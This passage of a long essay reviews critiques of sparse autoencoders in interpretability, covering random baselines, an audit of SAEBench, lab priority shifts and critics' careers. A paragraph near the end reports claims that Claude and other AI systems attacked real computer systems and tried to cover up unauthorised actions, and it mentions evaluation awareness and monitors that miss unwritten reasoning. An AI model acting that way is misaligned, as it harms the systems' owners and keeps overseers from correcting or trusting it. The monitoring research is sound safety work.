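| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing figure in the abstract comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Each baseline was clearly worse than the trained SAE on at least one test. The frozen encoder also did badly on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

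The editing scores should also be compared with a realistic minimum of about 0.5 rather than zero, because an edit that does nothing fails to change the country but preserves everything else. One baseline on another model, Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it still scored 0.485 for editing. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is much closer to that minimum than to the trained SAE's 0.720. In Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly have separated them from any baseline.

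In the later version, the team also tested whether the trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant. It was significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per SAE, these tests could easily miss a real difference. The word "match" is therefore too strong, but training the decoder still improved probing by only 0.03.

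### Why a random decoder can score well

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns from real activations. For each random direction, it learns which inputs the autoencoder can reconstruct better by adding some of that direction. These inputs will often have something in common, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with random directions in BERT.

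Having many latents also helps probing, because researchers use labelled examples to choose the best of 73,728, and some will track the concept reasonably well by luck. Korznikov and colleagues give this explanation themselves.

Editing is different because it uses the decoder to turn the altered latents back into an activation. This is probably why the fully frozen decoder did badly at it and the soft-frozen one did well.

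The soft-frozen decoder can change more than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This is much larger than the similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is typically about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline must succeed by combining nearly random directions. However, a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature, and every latent in this baseline could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature.

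Their follow-up suggests that this freedom matters. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. With a completely frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions, the score was 0.562. Probing results barely changed as they tightened the limit, which supports their claim that probing is insensitive to what the decoder learns.

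So the experiment is stronger evidence against the metrics than against SAEs. Researchers can learn when a latent is active from a clear description and a good probing score, but they learn almost nothing about whether its direction represents the same thing in the model. This matters for steering because steering depends on the direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that an SAE might represent concepts with groups of latents. The five-latent probing test partly addresses this objection, and there trained SAEs beat the best baselines by 3% to 8%. They call this difference marginal and add that researchers label and steer with individual latents, so relying on groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs.

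### A narrower abstract

According to the first abstract, the results showed that SAEs "fail at their core task" and, in their current state, don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. A blunter summary on the Hugging Face page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* called SAEs "barely better than random baselines".

The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) keeps the same three pairs of scores but changes the conclusions. The low recovery rate now applies to three of four designs, so TopK may be an exception. The abstract now concludes from the artificial data that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, not that SAEs fail. It ends by calling current metrics "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features and offering the baselines as a protocol for future work.

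Heap and colleagues had narrowed their claims in a similar way when they revised *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new wording in both papers fits the evidence better. Korznikov and colleagues' revision was also partly a change of emphasis, because they had already written in February that they weren't judging SAEs as a paradigm. They now recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and compare them on each metric, rather than use a single passing threshold.

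It is unclear from the ICML listing whether the paper was in the main conference or a workshop, but a workshop is more likely. The later version includes the checklist that another conference, NeurIPS, requires from authors, so the team had probably submitted it there. The organisers of ICML's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop wrote in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* that they welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS.

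### An audit of SAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Karvonen, Tigges and colleagues (2025) compiled it so that researchers could tell whether a new design was an improvement. In May 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's 15 authors, published an audit of it, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He examined six of SAEBench's metrics and advised researchers to stop using two of them.

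Both rejected metrics come from work by Sam Marks and colleagues, including the experiment on occupation and gender. They test whether removing latents has a targeted effect:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** Train a probe on deliberately biased data, for example biographies in which all the doctors are men. Remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
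- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** Train a separate probe for each of several professions. Remove the latents that matter most to one probe and measure how much more it suffers than the others.

Researchers choose how many latents to remove, and 10 is a common setting.

Chanin first tested whether repeated runs of a metric give the same SAE the same score. He ran each metric five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single run on each to distinguish them reliably.

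| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall editing score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs would have to differ by nearly the whole average score to be distinguishable. The table also applies to the random baselines, since Korznikov and colleagues used the probing test with five datasets. Their gap of 0.03 between the baselines and trained SAEs is smaller than a single run can detect. They averaged three runs, which helps, but this metric is still weak evidence on whether the baselines match trained SAEs.

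The second test was whether scores improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and saved 28 checkpoints of each. When he removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the usual 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

He then trained four close variants of one design, three times each, because researchers usually want to compare small changes like these. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the others were the overall RAVEL score and two versions of probing on 113 datasets. On several measures, including some settings of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

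For the third test, Chanin needed SAEs whose true quality he could calculate. He used an artificial model with 16,384 known features, which he and Garriga-Alonso had introduced in *SynthSAEBench* (2026). Some features occur only when a broader feature is also present, as they might in language. He trained 35 SAEs on the model and added a perfect one built from the true features. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the SAEs agreed with a ranking by how closely their directions matched the true ones. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

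| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but at that setting it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin varied the artificial model, SCR's agreement with true quality at this setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. TPP agreed better with true quality when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to have learned, so it seems to measure something other than what its designers intended.

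Chanin couldn't run the third test on automated interpretability, which needs real text, or on RAVEL, which needs a real language model. The consistency of these two metrics in the first test therefore doesn't show that they measure the right thing. RAVEL had the smallest reliable difference in the table, but a partly random SAE scored as well on it as a trained one.

These problems affect decisions about SAE design. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), for example, evaluated a change to SAE training with five measures, including SCR and TPP. A design could score best in such a comparison because of noise, and later researchers might build on that design.

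The most reliable metric in the audit was a probing test with 113 datasets, which SAEBench's maintainers had added after the benchmark's publication. The test is based on a critique of SAEs, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin attributes its reliability to the large number of datasets and more careful probe fitting, and suggests that other metrics could improve in the same way. He also cites the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues and describes his audit as complementary to their work.

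### Google DeepMind after March 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in March 2025 to do less basic research on SAEs, but it continued to release them, including in Gemma Scope 2, whose technical report was published later that year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on 1 December 2025, described a broader change. Five of the six people who wrote the Gemma Scope 2 report also co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision*.

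They wrote that over the past year the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to "pragmatic interpretability". The researchers now try to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choose those they are best placed to work on, and measure progress with experiments. Kantamneni and Engels had drawn a similar lesson about measuring progress from their probing work.

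The team also had a positive example in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, with this work, which had influenced him.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's researchers still used SAEs in 2026, mainly to investigate model behaviour. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and described the usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, then look at which latents were active. Some of these represent more general tendencies, such as distress or evaluation awareness. The team can then use those latents as probes to monitor other conversations, or trace how they contributed to the behaviour. For the Claude Opus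 4.6 system card, which describes the model's testing, the team compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

The first step is the kind of discovery for which Peng and colleagues had defended SAEs, and an investigator can check a suggestive latent by other means before relying on it. But when researchers use the latent as a monitoring probe, the comparison with ordinary probes is relevant again.

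Der and colleagues wanted to solve practical problems with using SAEs. An SAE gives a separate list of active latents for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of activations to read. Many of these concern syntax or particular words and are irrelevant to safety.

They therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the new SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

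A language model judge preferred the new SAE's description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten using only the latents, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. Averaging seems to make the latents easier to read but less detailed. Both SAEs were trained, so the comparison doesn't show how a partly random one would have done.

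Anthropic also developed tools that aren't SAEs. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The original lens averages many such tables, taken at different tokens, into one linear map for each layer. The new version groups similar activations first and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. Kola Ayonrinde, who led the project, also co-wrote SAEBench.

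In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had made a larger change over the previous year, shifting towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Before that, the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, for which it had built its SAEs. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

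Lindsey first attributes the shift to the current needs of safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. These reasons concern how new models behave, whereas those Google DeepMind gave in March 2025 were largely about how well SAEs performed.

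## Credit, publication and jobs for the critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited several critiques in March 2025, when it cut back its basic research on SAEs. In December 2025 it announced that it had turned towards work with quicker practical uses. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, but the main reasons Lindsey gave for it had to do with new models. Critics get credit when their work changes a laboratory's plans, when a conference accepts their paper, or when developers start using the checks they recommend. The public record of whether critics found jobs in the field is patchy.

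### Fourteen critics and their jobs

These are 14 of the people behind the main critiques, in the order the critiques appeared. The entries come from personal pages, employers' pages and the affiliations on papers. Several of those pages are undated, so the last column gives the latest position on record.

| Critic | Position when the critique appeared | Critique and venue | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
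| Peter Hase | PhD student, University of North Carolina (2023) | Tracing and editing, NeurIPS 2023 | Anthropic (February 2025), then Schmidt Sciences |
| Aleksandar Makelov | MATS scholar (November 2023) | Subspace patching, ICLR 2024 | Independent researcher (2024) |
| Georg Lange | MATS scholar (November 2023) | Subspace patching, ICLR 2024 | Independent researcher (2026) |
| Atticus Geiger | Stanford PhD in 2023, post that November not found | Subspace patching, ICLR 2024; AxBench, ICML 2025 | Head of the Pr(Ai)²R Group (January 2025), then research with Goodfire (2025–2026) |
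| David Chanin | LASR Labs and University College London (September 2024) | Feature absorption, NeurIPS 2025 | MATS fellow (undated) |
| Zhengxuan Wu | PhD student, Stanford (January 2025) | AxBench, ICML 2025 | Google DeepMind (2026) |
| Aryaman Arora | PhD student, Stanford (January 2025) | AxBench, ICML 2025 | Still a PhD student, and part-time at Transluce (undated) |
| Thomas Heap | PhD student, Bristol (January 2025) | Random networks, ICLR 2026 | Not found |
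| Tim Lawson | PhD student, Bristol (January 2025) | Random networks, ICLR 2026 | PhD student, Bristol (undated) |
| Lucy Farnik | PhD student, Bristol (January 2025) | Random networks, ICLR 2026 | PhD student, Bristol (until 2027) |
| Laurence Aitchison | Academic, Bristol (January 2025) | Random networks, ICLR 2026 | Senior lecturer, Bristol (undated) |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Master's student, MIT (February 2025) | Probing, ICML 2025 | Accepted for a PhD at Berkeley (April 2025) |
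| Joshua Engels | PhD student, MIT, and MATS fellow (February 2025) | Probing, ICML 2025 | Google DeepMind (undated) |
| Anton Korznikov | Not found (February 2026) | Partly random SAEs, listed at ICML 2026 | Not found |

Two of the critics, Wu and Engels, now work at Google DeepMind, which had trained the SAEs they tested. Wu was in the third year of a PhD when AxBench appeared, and has since finished it and works on interpretability at the company. According to his MATS profile, *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, Engels is on the safety team, where he studies post-training and stress-tests alignment. The most recent record for his co-author Kantamneni is SCAI's conference profile, *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), from the April after their paper appeared.

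Hase, one of the earliest critics, gave a talk in Chicago in February 2025, *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, as an Anthropic researcher, a post he describes as a residency. He now works on interpretability programmes at a philanthropic organisation that funds the field, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase*, and is a visiting researcher at Stanford.

In January 2025, Geiger was leading his own research group. That autumn he gave one of three guest lectures at Stanford that Goodfire counts as its own, and a list of research from Goodfire includes a May 2026 piece with Geiger as first author. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month with Geiger as one of its four senior authors, criticises the common method of steering in a straight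 line and offers a replacement. The team found that one model's activations for the days of the week form a loop. Moving an activation around the loop changed the model's answer one day at a time, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't adjacent.

Heap expected to finish his PhD at Bristol in 2025, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The University of Bristol lists Aitchison as a senior lecturer and the other two as doctoral students. The university's *Lucy Farnik* includes a concrete case in which SAE-based interpretability fails among the promised results of her doctorate. Farnik now studies AI agents. Arora tells prospective students in *Recruiting* that he now does part-time research at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, alongside his PhD.

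Makelov, who has a PhD from MIT, called himself an independent researcher in 2024, after finishing MATS. Lange was still independent in 2026. By then, according to Foresight Institute's *Georg Lange*, he was building AI agents to trace a model's computations, partly to improve dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs.

### Critics who also built methods

Makelov's next papers after the patching critique were about SAEs, and one was favourable to them. With Lange and Nanda, he had proposed testing SAEs on the name-order task from the patching critique, with features learned from labels as an upper benchmark. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, then compared standard SAEs with TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. When SAEs were chosen for editing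 by a rule that takes little compute, the best ones steered the model about as well as the labelled features. TopK SAEs almost matched them in edit quality. A workshop at ICML 2024 gave the paper a spotlight.

This isn't a change of mind, because the earlier critique was about patching. It also doesn't contradict AxBench, because Makelov studied one narrow task and didn't compare SAEs with prompting. Potts, one of AxBench's authors, cites the earlier evaluation by Makelov, Lange and Nanda to show that SAEs trained on text from the task do better on it than general-purpose ones. He considers choosing that text a form of supervision.

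Many of the other critics had also worked on SAE methods. ICML published a paper by Engels and others on adapting language models to work better with SAEs in the same year as the probing critique, according to ML Anthology's paper index *Tegmark, Max*. Lawson had developed an SAE variant for finding latents shared across a model's layers, described in the University of Bristol's *Tim Lawson*. Chanin helped build SAEBench before he audited it. In *About*, Leask lists both BatchTopK, a widely used SAE design, and a critique called *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. It is therefore hard to treat the critics as a separate group and compare how they fared with how the method's supporters did.

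### What the job histories can show

Five researchers who worked on these methods had spent time at the MATS programme, too few to estimate whether laboratories hire supporters more often than critics. Cunningham listed MATS as an affiliation on the favourable SAE paper of September 2023 and was among Anthropic's authors by May 2024. Makelov and Lange listed it on a critique two months after the SAE paper, and both then worked independently. Makelov was still independent after he published a favourable result. Engels also co-wrote a critique at MATS, but went to Google DeepMind. Leask, who had published both kinds of paper after a stay at MATS, is a PhD student at Durham with a fellowship at another AI safety programme.

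Job histories also don't show who applied for which jobs or who turned down offers. Laboratories often recruit from Stanford and MIT, so Wu and Engels might have got similar jobs with different papers. Engels had also written the probing study with Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who worked at his future employer, so they had a chance to see his work up close, whatever the paper concluded.

The record rules out a blanket refusal to hire critics, but it can't show whether their critiques helped or hurt them. A better test would take everyone one mentor supervised over several years and compare the critics' jobs with the others' two years later. Nanda has had about 50 MATS scholars, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, which might be enough for a rough answer. Whoever ran the test would still have to decide how to classify people like Makelov and Leask.

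### Acceptance at conferences

Conferences accepted most of the main critiques. ICLR published the patching critique about half a year after the preprint. ICML accepted the probing study and the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which Arora lists as a spotlight paper. The Bristol team waited longer. The University of Bristol's page *Thomas Heap* dates their preprint to 29 January 2025, and the revised version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, appeared at ICLR 2026.

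*A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, described feature absorption in September 2024. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop that year and at the main conference in 2025 (ML Anthology, *Chanin, David*). The favourable evaluation by Makelov, Lange and Nanda similarly appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2024 and at the main conference in 2025 (ML Anthology, *Makelov, Aleksandar*).

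Reviewers don't seem to have kept criticism out of conferences. However, a critique is more likely to become well known if a conference accepts it, so any list of well-known critiques would miss rejected ones that nobody noticed. Conference acceptance also had little to do with influence over laboratories. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of priorities in a blog post, and Nanda presented the broader change of December 2025 in another pair of posts, including *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

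Author lists are a small example of how contributors can lose credit. Geiger was the third of four authors on the patching critique that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR. MATS and Makelov's own page both credit it to only Makelov, Lange and Nanda. Both lists match the original preprint, which Geiger advised on but did not co-author.

### Use of the recommended checks

The probing study had the clearest effect on how others test SAEs. SAEBench's maintainers added a test on the study's 113 datasets, and this test later proved the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. Goodfire's team on the Rakuten project used attention-based probes as a baseline, as the study had.

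The developers of DAS also took up part of the patching critique. Potts co-wrote the later paper on keeping patched activations close to normal ones. His June 2026 notes on the subject are more conciliatory than the group's 2024 reply. He still argues that the directions in the critique are mathematically real, but he accepts that a pathway no input can activate may not be relevant. He compares such a pathway to a person who could sing opera only under impossible cosmic circumstances.

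Potts adds that his group has compared DAS with random networks since its first paper. He says the best protection against spurious results is to require that a learned direction work on new cases. Makelov and colleagues had shown that a misleading direction can pass that test, at least on new sentences of the same kind.

Random baselines for SAEs have spread more slowly. Heap and colleagues recommended them in January 2025, and Korznikov's team proposed three specific ones in February 2026, which Chanin cited in May. But when Anthropic's researchers tested a new kind of SAE that June, they compared it with an ordinary trained SAE and did not report a comparison with a partly random one. This is only one example, and four months is a short time for a new control to spread. The probing test may have spread more easily because SAEBench's users could run it along with the other measures, whereas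 developers have to train extra SAEs for a random baseline.

### Influence on laboratories

Google DeepMind is the only laboratory that publicly connected a change in its plans to the critiques. But members of the team had co-written some of the studies that Smith and colleagues cited to support their own results. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing study, and Conmy co-wrote the one on unlearning. AxBench and Apollo Research's work on detecting deception came from outside the team.

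Nanda, the team's leader, had also begun to change his mind before most of this work appeared. According to his MATS profile, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. AxBench appeared in January 2025 and the probing study a month later, so neither can have started the change, though both may have strengthened it. His pessimism was about fully understanding networks rather than about SAEs alone, and his team released Gemma Scope in August 2024.

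Nothing comparable links the critiques to Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's researchers still called SAEs a valuable tool in June 2026, so Potts goes too far in thinking the company left them behind in March 2025 for transcoders and crosscoders, related methods that also learn sparse sets of latents.

### Nanda, MATS and the people behind the critiques

Five of the 14 critics had been MATS scholars or fellows: Makelov, Lange, Farnik, Engels and Chanin. MATS also counts the probing study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues as its research and lists Engels as the fellow. Participants spend 12 weeks in Berkeley under a mentor, and some continue for another 6 to 12 months in London. Critiques of public tools suit such a programme fairly well because newcomers can test models and SAEs that others have paid to train.

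Nanda mentored at least four of the five. He co-wrote the patching critique, the probing study and Leask's critique of SAEs. He also co-wrote Gemma Scope, BatchTopK and the paper that introduced gated SAEs (ML Anthology, *Nanda, Neel*). So some of the best-known criticism of these tools came from a group that was also building them.

This helped the critics by giving them a prominent co-author and access to people who knew the methods well. It also means that agreement between Nanda's papers is weaker evidence than the same agreement between researchers with no connection to each other. Hase, the AxBench team, the Bristol team and Korznikov's team all published without him, although Farnik had been his MATS scholar until July 2024, according to Farnik's *cv*. Chanin's absorption paper came from LASR Labs, a research programme in London. His MATS project produced another critique, *Sparse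 but Wrong*, written with Garriga-Alonso, which argues that an SAE learns the wrong features if researchers choose the wrong number of active latents.

When Sharkey and colleagues released the field's review in January 2025, Geiger was the only one of the 14 critics among its 29 authors. But at least six other authors have co-written critiques of SAEs: Nanda, Tegmark, Conmy, Joseph Bloom, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Sharkey. Sharkey had helped to propose SAEs in 2022 and later joined Leask in arguing that they don't find a unique set of basic units. The review's author list therefore includes several senior co-authors of critiques, but hardly any of the junior researchers who led them. Timing partly explains this, because AxBench and the random-network paper came out in the same month as the review, and the probing study followed in February. But Hase, Makelov, Lange and Chanin had published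 earlier and weren't included either.

### Potts's complaint about insiders

In the notes to his song, Potts writes that people equated interpretability with SAEs from about 23 May 2024, around the time of Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration, until 26 March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team announced its change of priorities. He had warned on X in August 2024 that the rush to SAEs seemed premature because they had no record of empirical successes. Makelov's favourable workshop paper had appeared the month before, but it covered only one task. Potts says that most negative evaluations carried little weight until "influential insiders to the SAE movement" voiced doubts. Attitudes then shifted abruptly and, he thinks, irrationally. He compares this to concluding that carpentry is useless because jigsaws are good only for certain cuts.

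Potts has a stake in this because he co-wrote AxBench, one of the negative evaluations in question, and DAS, a rival approach. He also advised both of AxBench's lead authors. None of that makes him wrong, and the dates can be used to partly check his claim.

| Critique | Appeared | Response from other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace patching | November 2023 | Reply by the DAS authors, January 2024 |
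| Feature absorption | September 2024 | Google DeepMind's team lists it among the flaws of SAEs, March 2025 |
| AxBench | January 2025 | Google DeepMind's team cites it, March 2025; rebuttals in 2025 and May 2026 |
| Random networks | January 2025 | Debate on X and on forums, including a reply from OpenAI's Leo Gao |
| Probing | February 2025 | Google DeepMind's team cites it, March 2025; SAEBench adds its datasets later |
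| Google DeepMind's post | March 2025 | Debate with researchers from Anthropic and Goodfire |
| Partly random SAEs | February 2026 | Chanin's audit cites it, May 2026 |

Other researchers clearly noticed these papers, including the ones from universities. But Potts's claim is about influence, which a reply or citation doesn't prove. The best evidence of influence is Google DeepMind's own explanation. The researchers there who changed course said that outside results, including AxBench, had helped persuade them. AxBench had appeared only about two months earlier.

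The dates also suggest that doubts from insiders were not enough to move the field away from SAEs. Conmy had published his negative result on unlearning by the time Kantamneni's team began its study. Leask's critique, with Sharkey, Nanda and Bloom among its authors, appeared at ICLR 2025, which had a submission deadline in October 2024. Yet by Potts's own account, the field stayed with SAEs until March 2025.

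In March 2025, a team with its own SAE programme said it would do less of this work. Such an announcement affects which projects get staff and computing power, and which topics look promising to students choosing one. It would have had these effects even if the experiment behind it had been weak. These effects seem to explain the abrupt shift better than deference to insiders' opinions does, though they support Potts's broader point that a few people strongly influence what the field studies.

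Another explanation is that the evidence had accumulated. AxBench, the random-network paper and the probing study all appeared within about two months of the announcement. A reader who had discounted each of them separately could reasonably have changed their mind when a fourth result agreed. The later studies also improved on AxBench's detection tests by using harder tasks and, in the probing study, searching for stronger baselines. But better baselines can't explain any neglect of AxBench's steering result, because AxBench had compared SAEs with prompting from the start.

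Readers also had a good reason to take insiders' doubts more seriously. Google DeepMind's team had put substantial resources into SAEs and would have benefited from a positive result, and Kantamneni and Engels said they had wanted SAEs to win. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, introduced both a benchmark and a method that competed with SAEs. A reader who knew nothing else about the studies could sensibly give more weight to a disappointed supporter than to a rival. But AxBench's results suggest that giving it less weight for this reason would have been mostly unfair, since its new method also lost to prompting.

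Nobody seems to have measured how attitudes changed, for example by counting new SAE papers or active SAE researchers each month, so it's hard to say how abrupt the shift was or how much of it followed the announcement. Potts's claim that some people overreacted is better supported, since Smith and colleagues' own conclusions were much milder.

### Who gets attention without a benchmark

Potts connects this history to a broader complaint about which research groups get attention. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability is still working out its goals and needs room to explore without fixed benchmarks. Potts partly sympathizes, but he thinks this freedom mainly benefits groups that are already popular. A benchmark lets an unknown group show that its idea works. He argues that Anthropic's ideas all get a great deal of attention without one, while other researchers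 usually have to earn it by doing well on a benchmark. He notes that his team built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, and that Anthropic could easily afford to do the same every week. He also admits that the lyric he is explaining is "sour grapes".

Anthropic published its Golden Gate work on its own website and didn't compare it with simply prompting the model to talk about the bridge. According to Potts, the field committed itself to sparse autoencoders when that work came out. He also points out that researchers had proposed them by 2013, and that a method called SPINE applied them to word vectors in 2017. He thinks these earlier researchers deserve much more credit than they have received.

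Other cases fit less well. The Bristol team had no benchmark and no famous laboratory behind it, but its random-network paper spread quickly within the field, helped by a post from a well-known researcher. Cunningham and colleagues attracted interest with small open models a month before Anthropic published its first SAE paper. Anthropic's 2024 results came from a commercial model whose internals outsiders couldn't examine. Researchers would probably have paid attention to such results whoever published them, so the Golden Gate episode can't show how much of the attention was due to Anthropic's reputation.
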